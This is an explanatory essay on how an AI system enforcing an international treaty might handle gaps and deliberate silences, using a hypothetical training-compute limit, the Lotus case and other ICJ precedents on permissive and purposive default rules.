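# Default rules for gaps and silences in treaties enforced by AI

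## What a treaty gap is and why an AI enforcer needs a default

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Every treaty has gaps, because its negotiators cannot foresee every situation and cannot settle some of the questions they do foresee. States have mostly dealt with a gap by arguing over it if it comes up, taking it to a court, or leaving it unresolved. That becomes harder with an AI enforcer, which is an AI system that the parties have charged with judging compliance with a treaty and applying the consequences, or with refusing to carry out breaches. The system has to do something whenever it encounters a gap, and what it does is its default rule, meaning the rule that applies when the parties have not said otherwise. It could treat silence as permission, fill the gap from the purpose of the treaty, decline to decide, or borrow a rule from contract law.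 The parties could also make this choice themselves by writing a default into the text.

### Gaps and ambiguous words

A gap, or silence, is a question that arises under a treaty and that its text does not answer. This differs from an ambiguity, where the text has a relevant word but the word has several possible meanings. If a treaty bans "vessels" from a strait and a seaplane lands there, the interpreter must decide whether "vessels" includes seaplanes. The commentary chapter *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* begins by observing that every legal text raises doubts of this kind. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) gives examples of gaps from contract law, where the contract had no term for what happened: a price depended on a published index that disappeared, or a music hall burned down after someone had hired it.

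Contract lawyers use "interpretation" for choosing among meanings and "construction" for supplying a missing term. Arbel and Hoffman describe the boundary as the point where judges stop reading and start deciding. They think judges need to cross that boundary less often than scholars suppose, because the rest of a contract often lets a reader work out what the parties would have written on the missing point. But they make an exception for cases where the parties deliberately disagreed, which are common in treaties.

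Quane (2014), in *Silence in International Law*, reports a finer classification by the jurist Lucien Siorat, who counted five ways in which the law can fall short of a case. The wording may be obscure, the treaty may bear on the case only indirectly, the silence may be unintended, the states may have intended the silence, or the parties may dislike a good rule. Only the unintended and intended silences are gaps in the sense used here, and Siorat thought a court should treat them differently. He argued that when the states intended the silence, only a compromise between them can supply the answer, and the court must declare a non liquet, a finding that it cannot decide the case because the law gives no answer.

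Whether a treaty has a gap also depends on which sources one consults. A treaty may not address a question that another rule of international law settles, and lawyers use a technique called systemic integration to bring such rules in. Quane points out that judges keep to the formal sources of law, while diplomats also argue from declarations and other soft law and so find fewer silences. The people who build an AI enforcer have to choose which of these sets of sources to give it, and that choice determines how many gaps it will find.

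### Two states and a limit on training

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a training run is the computation in which a developer adjusts a model to its data. The developer can have an existing model write some of that data, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. During the negotiations, A and B discussed whether computing spent on generating such data counts towards the limit. They could not agree, so they left the question out of the treaty.

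B then uses 4 × 10^26 operations to generate data and another 0.8 × 10^26 to train a model on it. If only training counts, B has used 80% of its limit. If data generation counts too, the total is 4.8 × 10^26, nearly five times the limit.

This is a deliberate silence, a gap that exists because the parties knew of the question and could not agree on it. A and B chose no word to settle it, and both delegations knew that the term "training run" did not contain the answer, so an interpreter could not claim to find it there. One could object that this is only a dispute about what "training run" means. The objection has some force, since the border between a gap and a dispute over wording is not sharp, but the negotiating history makes this a gap.

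### Why negotiators leave gaps

Disagreement is the hardest cause of gaps to remove. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number summed up the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The two governments never resolved that difference, and they could agree on a treaty only by leaving out underground testing. The treaty they signed that August covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

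Other gaps are oversights. Drafters who picture a training run as one job in one data centre may write no rule for a run that several countries share. Negotiators also leave out some undisputed questions that they have noticed, because settling them isn't worth the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, mention time pressure and delegations short of diplomatic resources. They think AI could make detailed treaties more practical, because AI agents can read much longer texts than negotiators have usually produced. A treaty could then set separate obligations for a single military base or data centre, and could include conditional rules for technologies that do not exist yet. But they concede that longer texts introduce new ambiguities, and that some states will only ever agree on superficial ideas.

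Sometimes the parties prefer to have somebody answer a question later. The 1946 whaling convention lets a commission make limited amendments, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has its own tribunal. Quane adds that lawmakers may also stay silent because they regard the matter as one for national law.

An AI enforcer cannot treat an oversight and a deliberate silence the same way. If the parties overlooked an issue, it makes sense to ask what they would have written had they noticed it. That question doesn't help if they noticed the issue and chose to write nothing. Because both gaps look the same in the treaty, the enforcer can tell them apart only from evidence outside the text, above all the negotiating record. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that such records are often scattered across conference files or closed to outsiders.

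### Consent and Article 31

Most theories of international law start from the idea that a treaty binds its parties because they consented to it, and that the interpreter's job is to establish what they jointly intended. The rules for doing so are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Article 31, which Villiger (2009) discusses in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, requires good faith and the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, read in context and "in the light of its object and purpose", meaning the aims of the treaty as a whole. The context includes the preamble and annexes. An interpreter must also take account of the parties' later agreements and practice, and of other international law that applies between them. Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult the negotiating record if the meaning is still obscure or the result is absurd.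 These rules are also customary law, so they bind even states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States. They do not specify who may interpret a treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi see no bar to a machine interpreting one to govern its own conduct. Gaps are difficult because Article 31 is a method for reading terms, and A and B wrote none about data generation. The interpreter is left with the consent they gave and the purpose they declared, which can support different conclusions.

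### What an AI enforcer could look like

In the most developed proposal, Maas and Olasunkanmi describe AI agents that loyally follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. The idea adapts law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*) define as agents that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

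In one version, a treaty-following agent would write out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action. It checks whether the goal or the plan might breach any provision of the treaty and works through the plausible readings of each relevant provision. Where the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings. Then it estimates how likely its conduct is to breach the treaty, and refuses if the likelihood exceeds an acceptable level of legal risk, which the parties may have fixed in advance. The attraction for governments is that each could rely on the other's agents with fewer intrusive inspections.

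A gap disrupts this procedure early on. Suppose B orders an agent to generate the data. The agent searches the treaty for a provision that the order might breach. If it takes the limit to concern only the training itself, it finds nothing to weigh and starts work. If it searches more broadly, it finds the limit, cannot decide between two readings and falls back on its risk threshold. Either way, nothing that A and B agreed on decides the matter. A's agents might also reach a different conclusion from B's. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would want agents that ignored the national interest when several readings are defensible, and they accept that some asymmetry between the parties may result.

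An AI enforcer could instead act as a judge. One party would file a complaint, both would make their case, and the system would rule on whether a breach occurred. But Maas and Olasunkanmi would leave final authority over a treaty's meaning with independent human experts, and they suggest a specialised tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. An apparently novel Canadian decision has already set aside a commercial arbitration award for overreliance on AI, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports.

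Or the system could watch a measurement and apply a consequence when it crosses a threshold, such as notifying the other party or suspending a benefit. That requires good records of computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose verifying an AI slowdown by having companies log all their workloads in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one AI chip), with details such as the type of work, the model and the data. The companies would then disclose how much of their computing goes to improving capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown. They argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. More accurate records would not resolve the case of A and B, though, because even if the log showed exactly 0.8 and 4, somebody would still have to tell the system whether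 to add them.

### What exists in December 2026

Treaty-following agents are a proposal. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider current agents too brittle and unreliable for this use, and design their scheme for more capable agents that they expect in the near to medium term. Some of their concerns may soon be outdated. O'Keefe and colleagues note that one model earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while a successor had earned several A+ grades by 2025. But no state has a stake in the answer to an exam question, so good grades are weak evidence of how an agent would hold up against a state that does.

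There are also few agreements for such a system to enforce. In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page AI safety accord at the White House that calls for "robust internal controls" and outside auditors. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord is not a treaty, and an enforcer would have no penalty to apply.

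Work on firmer arrangements is mostly about verification, which has to come before any enforcement. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for independently auditable constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compare verification by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure. They find that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that all need further research and testing.

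### Why an enforcer cannot wait for a case

A court can leave a treaty gap unresolved for decades, because it acts only when a party brings a case and, between states, generally needs the consent of both. Its inaction until then does not settle what the treaty allows. If B generates its data in the meantime, it does so at its own legal risk, and A can protest, threaten or offer a deal.

An enforcer that acts continuously has no such interval. Each time an agent checks an order, it either carries the order out or refuses, and a sanctions system either applies a sanction or doesn't. Asking A and B for instructions does not avoid the choice, because while they confer, the enforcer is either permitting data generation by letting B's machines run or prohibiting it by keeping them idle. Doing nothing is therefore also a default, and it is easy to adopt without noticing.

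In the case of A and B, the enforcer must decide early because data generation comes before training. If data generation counts, B reaches 10^26 operations after generating a quarter of its data, before it has begun to train. The enforcer then has no training run to judge. It can let B continue, though B may finish generating the data before A and B settle their dispute, or it can stop B because of a training run that may never happen.

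The number of decisions makes this worse, since Maas and Olasunkanmi estimate that each agent would record tens or hundreds of thousands a year. They suggest that agents could save computing by looking up how other agents reasoned in similar situations. This is sensible, but it means that one agent's improvised answer about data generation could become every agent's answer within days, without any judge having considered it. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same worry about domestic law. The designers of a law-following agent must decide whether it interprets laws by their text or their purpose, and must be comfortable with machines applying that decision automatically and on a large scale. They cite work on European data protection law, where comprehensive automated monitoring could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways that legislators never intended.

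A system that only rules on disputes avoids part of the problem because it can wait for a complaint, as a court does. But someone still has to decide what B may do until the ruling.

Human officials face the same problem. An export-control officer must also grant, refuse or delay a licence application. But the officer can consult the ministry, and governments often tolerate an unclear result that neither of them had to endorse. An AI enforcer leaves less room for that, because the parties can test it before they sign. A's engineers can give it B's exact plan and see what it does. So although A and B avoided the question of data generation in the treaty, they face it again when they specify the system. If they avoid it there too, the developers will answer it for them, possibly without knowing that anyone disagreed.

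## Silence as permission: the Lotus principle

The simplest rule A and B could give their enforcer is that whatever the treaty does not prohibit is permitted. International lawyers call this the Lotus principle, after a French steamship that sank a Turkish one in 1926. The resulting judgment is still the usual authority for the rule, although the court's decision was narrower.

### The collision and the judgment

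*The Aesthetic Authority of Law* (Jeutner, 2025) reprints the judgment, which opens with facts that neither government disputed. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt collided on the high seas, a few miles north of Cape Sigri in the Aegean. The Boz-Kourt broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus continued to Constantinople, where the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and the captain of the Turkish ship. A criminal court tried both for manslaughter, sentenced Demons to 80 days in prison and fined him 22 pounds.

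France protested that only its own courts could try the officer of a French ship. The two governments agreed to take the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ). Both were parties to a 1923 convention on jurisdiction, but its Article 15 merely referred them to "the principles of international law". The court therefore had to decide what those principles required, and first which side had to produce a rule. France argued that Turkey needed a rule authorising the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

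The court ruled for Turkey on 7 September 1927, by the president's casting vote after the judges split six to six. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, through treaties or accepted usage, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". It then looked for a prohibition in scholarly writings, national court decisions and treaties, and found none. France had pointed out that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions. The court answered that such restraint creates a custom only if states hold back because they feel legally obliged to.

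### What the court decided and what the maxim adds

In *Rescuing the Lotus Case from its undeserved bad press*, Serdy (2026) separates the case's rule about jurisdiction from the broad maxim that people now associate with it, that everything not prohibited is permitted. Under the rule, when ships of two states collide, each state may prosecute if some element of the offence occurred on its ship. Serdy thinks the court got this right, and that one can agree without accepting the maxim.

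States later reversed the Lotus rule for collisions. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may now prosecute. But the reasoning in Lotus still has support elsewhere. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that India shared jurisdiction with Italy over shots fired at two Indian fishermen from an Italian ship, the Enrica Lexie. *Might Contain Traces of Lotus* (2023) counts that award and a 2019 judgment of the law of the sea tribunal as endorsements of Lotus, after a century of relative neglect by the ICJ.

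The judgment also contains limits that the maxim leaves out. Right after the sentence about restrictions, the court added that no state may exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. For acts of that kind, silence already meant prohibition in 1927. Turkish officers could not have boarded the Lotus at sea to investigate, for example. The court also held that it would have reached the same result on the French approach, because France would first have had to prove a general ban on trying foreigners for acts abroad. The maxim was therefore arguably unnecessary to the decision. Judge Altamira, whose dissent Vos (2013) quotes in *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*, correctly warned that it would be very difficult to stop people reading the decision more broadly than the court intended.

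The Lotus case also differs from the case of A and B because the 1927 court dealt with a silence in general international law, whereas a treaty gap is a silence in one agreement. A closer precedent is the Haya de la Torre case of 1951, which Vöhringer (2021) discusses in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*. Colombia had unlawfully granted diplomatic asylum to a Peruvian refugee, and the relevant convention had no definite rule on whether Colombia must hand him over. The ICJ held that the absence of a rule could not create an obligation, and left the matter to be decided on grounds of convenience and politics.

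### The case for permission

The main argument for the permissive default is consent. B agreed to a limit on training runs but not to one on data generation, so an enforcer that stopped B from generating data would be imposing an obligation that B had declined in the negotiations. This argument is stronger for a deliberate silence than for an oversight. With an oversight, A can argue that B would have agreed if asked, but here A did ask. Vöhringer recounts that the ICJ reasoned the same way about weapons in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, holding that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments. Serdy, a former government official, estimates that states themselves think this way 98% of the time, the exception being when they are suing.

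A can object that it never agreed to unlimited data generation either. The usual answer is that a state must consent to be bound but needs no consent to be free. This assumes that states were free before there was any law between them, which many international lawyers no longer accept. They treat sovereignty as something that international law grants and defines. On their view, a state's freedom needs a legal basis as much as its obligations do, which makes the consent argument somewhat weaker.

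The default is also predictable and easy to check. The enforcer searches for a prohibition, and if it finds one, it can cite the article for both parties to read. Requiring a permission for every act would be unworkable, since no treaty lists everything a data centre does in a day. The 1927 court similarly worried that the French approach would often paralyse national courts. Vöhringer gives the example of an unexpected pandemic, in which governments that needed prior authorisation would have to wait for a new rule before responding.

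But checking is easy only if the search is narrow. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Of Open and Closed Systems* (2026) that when treaty provisions run out, a lawyer must look for a custom, a general principle or an available analogy before concluding that there is freedom to act. How much freedom remains depends on how far that search goes. An enforcer that followed Kolb would have to ask whether generating data is analogous to training on it, which is roughly the question A and B could not agree on. Parties that want a default they can check quickly have to confine the search to the text and accept that the enforcer will ignore some of the law a court would apply.

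The last advantage is that the enforcer gets little power, because it does not write missing terms. When it finds no prohibition, the decision about data generation stays with B's government, and A can bargain with that government. But the enforcer still has to decide whether "training run" already covers the case, and a biased or careless reading would settle the matter before any default applied.

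A related presumption, *in dubio mitius* ("in doubt, the milder"), helps at that stage. If an interpreter cannot choose between two readings of an obligation, the presumption favors the one that restricts the state less. It applies to ambiguous words, while the Lotus principle applies to gaps. An enforcer with both rules would not need to decide whether A and B disagree over a gap or over wording, because both rules would favor B. The drawback is that states accept limits in a treaty in exchange for limits on each other, so resolving every doubt in favor of the state under the limit gives the other state less than it bargained for. Article 31 also contains no instruction to read obligations narrowly.

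### The argument from omission

Those who read silence as permission can also argue from what the negotiators left out. If a treaty lists pre-training and fine-tuning as parts of a training run but not data generation, the omission suggests that data generation doesn't count. The argument is stronger when the negotiating record shows that a delegation proposed a term, failed to get it and signed anyway. An interpreter who then reads the term into the treaty gives that delegation what it could not get by bargaining.

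France made an argument of this kind in the Lotus case. During the negotiations for the 1923 convention, Turkey had proposed an amendment to extend its jurisdiction to some crimes committed in third countries. The British delegate rejected it, the French and Italian delegates had reservations, and the drafting committee left it out. France concluded that the other parties had refused Turkey the power it was now using.

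The court rejected France's argument. It thought the text clear enough to make the drafting record irrelevant, and it found that the record did not help France anyway. Only the British delegate had given reasons, so nobody knew why the others had objected. The committee had also discarded an earlier draft that confined Turkish jurisdiction to crimes committed in Turkey, which could suggest "with equal justification" that the parties wanted no limit at all. With both proposals gone, only the reference to general international law remained.

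If the record shows that A proposed to count "computing used to generate training data" and B refused, that is decent but not conclusive evidence for B. A may have withdrawn the proposal because it thought the existing words were sufficient, or to save the treaty while reserving its position. If B had also proposed to exclude data generation and A had refused, the two omissions would cancel out. Deliberate silences will often have a record like this, since each side tries to get its own answer into the text before settling for no answer. The argument from omission is most useful where only one side made a proposal, so an enforcer that searches the record for A's failed proposals has to search for B's as well.

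### Whether the absence of a prohibition is a permission

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that silence logically had to mean permission. Luterstein (2017) sets out Kelsen's reasoning in *El principio de prohibición y la clausura del derecho internacional*. When one state sues another, the court either finds an obligation and rules for the claimant, or finds none and dismisses the claim, because what is not prohibited is permitted. The law gives an answer in both cases, so there are no gaps. Kelsen thought that people who complain of a gap mean that they find the law's answer unjust or politically unsatisfactory.

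The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin replied that "permitted" has two meanings. Take a set of norms and some act. The act is weakly permitted if no norm prohibiting it follows from the set. It is strongly permitted if a norm allowing it does follow. Kelsen's maxim then has two versions:

- Weak: if no prohibition of the act follows from the norms, then no prohibition of the act follows from the norms.
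- Strong: if no prohibition of the act follows from the norms, then a permission of the act follows from the norms.

The weak version is true of every legal system, but only because it is a tautology. The strong version is substantive, but it holds only where the legal system is complete. One way to complete a system is to add a closure rule, which permits whatever the other norms leave unregulated. Liberal criminal law has such a rule, since nothing is a crime unless a law makes it one. Alchourrón and Bulygin saw no reason to assume that every legal system has one.

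Without a closure rule, Kelsen's courtroom argument fails. A judge who faces an unregulated act has a duty either to condemn or to dismiss, but this entails neither a duty to condemn nor a duty to dismiss. The judge has no duty to condemn, but that is not the same as having a duty to dismiss, and the norms justify neither ruling.

Luterstein concludes that the 1927 court found only a weak permission, which leaves the gap open. Quane reports a similar reading by the legal theorist Jörg Kammerhofer, who thinks the court meant only a factual freedom. In his view, it would be odd to say that international law permits people to sharpen pencils just because it has no rule about it. Quane notes that the court is more commonly read as recognising a legal permission. The judgment is unclear on this point because the judges were not considering this distinction.

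An AI enforcer is in the same position as the judge, who can justify neither ruling. No default follows from logic alone, so if A and B want silence to mean permission, someone has to add that rule.

They also have to choose which kind of permission they mean. Suppose B starts generating data on a cloud service run by A's companies, A orders its own agents to cut B off, and the treaty has no provision against either action. If B has only a weak permission, both actions can go ahead, because the treaty prohibits neither. If B has a strong permission that others must respect, A's agents may have to refuse. Serdy warns against treating a weak permission as a strong one, and then treating the right as absolute. Even if B may generate data, it can still breach another duty by the way it does so, such as a duty to report how it uses its chips.

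### When two freedoms collide

A presumption of freedom works well when only one state's freedom is at stake, but in the Lotus case Turkey's freedom to prosecute limited France's freedom to exercise sole authority over its ships and their officers. The court could as easily have started from France's independence and required Turkey to justify restricting it. Lord Finlay came close to this in his dissent, where he read the question before the court as whether international law authorised the trial.

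Vos quotes the international lawyer Anthony D'Amato, who put the objection in a general form. D'Amato argued that whenever a state claims a freedom under international law, its act restricts some other state, because otherwise the matter would be purely domestic. He concluded that there is no prior freedom of action. Altamira thought that when two states make competing claims, each state's freedom depends on the other's express or tacit consent.

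The court gave both states jurisdiction over the collision. The negligence had occurred on the Lotus and the deaths on the Boz-Kourt, and the court thought that giving either country exclusive jurisdiction would neither satisfy justice nor protect the interests of both. This is sensible, but it does not follow from the maxim. The judges based their decision on fairness, and they could do so only because French and Turkish trials can both take place.

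Some conflicts can't be settled by letting both sides proceed. Suppose A and B share a data centre in a third country, under a treaty with no rule on who has priority. B wants to use the whole building for data generation, and A wants to use it for weather forecasts, but there is room for only one. The default permits both uses, so it doesn't help the enforcer decide which state gets the machines.

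Defenders can reply that any default would need a separate rule of priority for such cases, and that most gaps are not like this. The original dispute between A and B is not such a case, because B's data generation on its own chips may put A at a disadvantage but does not stop A from doing anything. If every competitive disadvantage counted as a restriction on another state's freedom, states would be permitted to do very little.

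### The Kosovo opinion and degrees of permission

The ICJ returned to the question in 2010. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". By ten votes to four, the court found that the declaration violated no rule. It did not consider whether Kosovo had a right to declare independence, and it observed that an act that breaks no rule is not necessarily the exercise of a right.

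Judge Bruno Simma voted for the result, but his *Declaration of Judge Simma* (Simma, 2010) described the court's reasoning as "an old, tired view of international law" that defers too much to state consent. He argued that if everything not prohibited is equally lawful, the law no longer distinguishes between what is tolerated, permitted and desirable. He also said the court had missed the chance to consider whether international law might be deliberately silent on a matter, so that an act could be "not illegal" without being legal.

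Unlike Siorat, Simma denied that deliberate silence has anything to do with a non liquet. In his view, the law is not unclear on a matter it has not regulated.

A defender of the permissive default can accept much of Simma's criticism. Simma's tolerated act is close to a weakly permitted one, so someone who claims only weak permission has already conceded that it carries no approval. A weaker reply is that degrees of lawfulness make no difference to a machine that must either run a job or refuse it. An enforcer has other options, since it could let B continue, notify A and log the operations in case the parties later agree to count them. If A and B adopt the permissive default, Simma's criticism is a good reason to have the enforcer report that it found no rule, instead of certifying that B complied.

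### A narrower presumption

Vöhringer accepts Simma's history but keeps the presumption that conduct is lawful until somebody shows a prohibition. The 1927 court assumed that states are bound only by their own will, which is no longer tenable. The ban on torture binds every state whether or not it agreed, and the UN Security Council can bind members that had no vote in its decision. But the presumption can be kept without that theory if prohibitions from any source count. Vöhringer finds the ICJ repeatedly reasoning this way. In the 1951 Fisheries case, it asked whether any rule prevented Norway from drawing its coastal baselines as it had, rather than whether any rule authorised them. He suspects that the court avoids the name "Lotus" because of the theory associated with it.

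Jurisdiction is the obvious counterexample to the Lotus principle. Lawyers now generally accept that a state needs a recognised ground, such as territory or nationality, before it can apply its laws to conduct, so silence here seems to mean prohibition. Vöhringer answers that requiring authorisation is logically the same as banning unauthorised conduct, so the law has only added a prohibition, and the presumption that states may do what is not prohibited still holds.

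The logic is correct, but it makes the presumption uninformative about what silence means in a particular treaty. If one can redescribe any restrictive regime as freedom plus a large prohibition, no single treaty could count against the presumption. Vöhringer more or less accepts this, since he holds that only a reversal across international law as a whole would refute the presumption.

Kolb's approach is more useful to the designers of an AI enforcer. He divides the law into open systems, where silence means permission, and closed systems, where it means prohibition. The law on resorting to force is closed because it is a general ban with a few exceptions. The law on weapons and methods of warfare is largely open, though the Martens clause adds a test of humanity. Under this approach, the designers would have to classify the treaty before choosing a default.

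A and B would also disagree about whether the treaty is a general prohibition or a general freedom with a limit. Vöhringer holds that once a general prohibition applies, the burden shifts to the state to show an exception, and he explains the ICJ's refusal to give a definite answer in its 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion this way. A could therefore describe the treaty as a ban on building models with more than 10^26 operations, from which B wants an exemption for data. B would describe it as a general freedom to compute, with one limit on training runs. B's description fits the text better, because the parties banned only training runs above a threshold. If they had banned all frontier development except for a list of approved activities, the same silence would count against B.

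### Balancing instead of permission

Hulsroj (2024), in *The emptiness at the heart of international law*, wants to abandon the Lotus principle altogether, calling it empty. He argues that the creators of the Permanent Court intended judges to balance the interests equitably instead when they could find no specific norm. He proposes that the ICJ use an advisory opinion to restore equitable balancing as the fallback.

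The weak version of the maxim is a tautology, so it is fair to call it empty, but a closure rule that the parties adopt themselves has content, and an enforcer can break it. Balancing does have an advantage when freedoms conflict. The shared jurisdiction in the 1927 Lotus judgment looks much more like a result of balancing than of the maxim.

The difficulty is that an AI enforcer would do the weighing. States that take a single dispute to a bench of judges accept some discretion and get a reasoned judgment in return. A and B would be giving the same discretion to a system that might use it thousands of times a year, with results that neither could foresee when it signed. And if the silence was deliberate, the two governments have already weighed the interests involved and failed to agree, and it is not clear why the enforcer's weighing should replace theirs.

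### The default applied to A and B

Under the permissive default, B's agent finds no prohibition on generating data and carries out the order. Only the training run counts toward the limit, and it reaches 80% of it, so the enforcer records no breach. A can verify this reasoning in a few minutes.

The same reasoning puts no upper limit on the computing B spends on data. B could spend ten or a hundred times as much and still be at 80%. It could also move work from training to data generation wherever that produced a better model. Whether the limit would still restrain B as A had hoped depends on how far generated data can replace computing spent on training, but an enforcer with this default never considers that question. A may do the same as B, so the rule is equal in law, but in practice it favours whichever state has more idle chips.

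A can propose an amendment, but B has little reason to accept one, because the default has already given B the result it failed to get in the negotiations. When silence is deliberate, the permissive default is therefore less neutral than it looks, since it settles the disputed point in favor of whichever side wanted fewer limits. If A knows before it signs that the enforcer will treat silence as permission, leaving the question open amounts to conceding it, and A should ask for something in return.

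## Filling gaps from the treaty's purpose

Purposive gap-filling means supplying a missing rule from the treaty's aims. Suppose A and B limited training to slow the development of powerful models. If generating data makes models more powerful, then counting the data toward the limit would serve that aim, even though A and B never wrote that rule. A would prefer this approach because it gives A the protection that the permissive default denies it. The drawback is that the interpreter writes part of the treaty, and international judges have long disagreed about how far they may go in doing so.

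### From a purpose to a missing rule

The interpreter starts with the treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider it but does not define it or provide a method for identifying it. Interpreters usually read the title and preamble, then look for what the operative articles have in common. The articles are often better evidence, since states will accept a grand preamble if the obligations are modest.

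Under the principle of effectiveness (*ut res magis valeat quam pereat*), an interpreter with two possible answers prefers the one that gives the provision some effect. Cautious interpreters use the principle only to reject answers that would make a provision useless, or nearly so, while bolder ones pick whichever answer best achieves the treaty's purpose. In its South West Africa judgment, the International Court of Justice (1966) called the scope of the bolder form, under which treaties must have "maximum effect", highly controversial.

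The cautious form may not settle the case of A and B. Even if generating data doesn't count toward the limit, the limit still restricts B, which cannot train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Whether it restricts B enough depends on how well generated data can replace training, which the interpreter has to find out.

The interpreter then looks at other law that binds both parties. This step, called systemic integration, is based on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which covers "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Suppose A and B had also joined a convention on reporting AI computing that defined a training run to include data generation. The interpreter could borrow that definition, although B would object that states accept broader definitions for statistics than for limits with penalties. When a treaty has many parties,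 lawyers disagree about whether the borrowed rule must bind all of them. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that it must, in a dispute over genetically modified crops.

Systemic integration can bring a whole body of outside law into a treaty's interpretation, as well as supply a missing detail. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the ICJ applied a 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States that allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The court read those words in light of the general law on self-defence and found that American attacks on Iranian platforms did not qualify. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that this displaced the treaty's own terms.

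If treaties and custom give no answer, the interpreter can turn to general principles of law, the third main source of international law. Members of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted the wording of twelve conclusions on these principles in April 2026 (*Daily Bulletin*, 2026). According to the draft text in the Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), lawyers mainly use these principles when other rules leave an issue wholly or partly unresolved. To derive one from national law, the interpreter compares legal systems from different regions, finds a principle they share, and checks that it is compatible with the international legal system.

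The commission also accepts principles that form within international law itself, though some states have objected. In *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?*, Weinem (2026) defends the commission's approach, explaining that such a principle must appear in various sources of international law and be intrinsic to the system, so an interpreter could not simply announce one.

This step probably would not help with data generation, because national legal systems share no principle about it. The nearest candidate is abuse of rights, a doctrine in many civil-law countries that stops people from using a right for an improper end. Common-law countries have no such general doctrine, so it might not qualify as a shared principle. Even if it did, it would apply to B only if B had moved computing into data generation to get around the limit, and developers also generate data for ordinary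 engineering reasons.

### The United Nations' power to claim compensation

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the ICJ whether the UN could bring a claim against a state responsible for injuring a UN agent, both for the UN's losses and for the victim's. Until then, states had brought such claims, usually for their own nationals. The UN Charter had no provision on claims by the UN.

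The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) is the standard example of filling a gap from a treaty's purpose. The court reasoned from the tasks that the Charter gives the UN and the duties it places on members that the organisation could not carry out those tasks without legal personality. It added that the UN could not work effectively if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. It therefore concluded that the members must have given the UN the capacity to bring claims. All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses.

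The claim for the victim's losses was harder to justify, because a state normally claims for its own nationals. The court reasoned that the UN sends agents into dangerous places and that they must be able to rely on its protection. If they had to depend on their home governments, they would lose their independence, which the Charter protects. The court concluded that the UN had the power to claim for these losses "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties". Four judges disagreed, including Green Hackworth, who argued that implied powers should cover only what is needed to exercise powers the Charter expressly grants. He saw no such need here, since the victim's own state could claim.

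The court then left another gap open. A victim's state and the UN might both bring claims, and no rule gave either priority. The court trusted the two to find solutions "inspired by goodwill and common sense", or to make agreements in advance. So even the leading case for filling gaps from a treaty's purpose did not treat every gap as one for judges to fill.

### The commission that one side would not join

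Fifteen months later, the court refused to repair treaties whose procedure for settling disputes had failed. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had promised to respect human rights in the peace treaties they signed after the Second World War. Disputes would go to a commission with one representative from each side and a third member chosen by both. If they could not agree on the third member within a month, either side could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one.

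When Western governments accused the three states of violating the treaties, the states declined to name their representatives. The court advised in March 1950 that they had a duty to do so, but they still refused. The General Assembly's original request had also asked whether, in that case, the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, so that a commission of two could decide.

In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950), the International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to two that the UN Secretary-General could not appoint the third member of a treaty commission when a government had refused to appoint its own member. The treaties let him act if the parties failed to agree on a third member, but the court considered a complete refusal to cooperate a different and much more serious case. A commission of two could decide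 only unanimously, whereas the treaties provided for majority decisions. The three governments were responsible for their breach, but the court said its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them", so the breach did not create a power that the treaties had not given.

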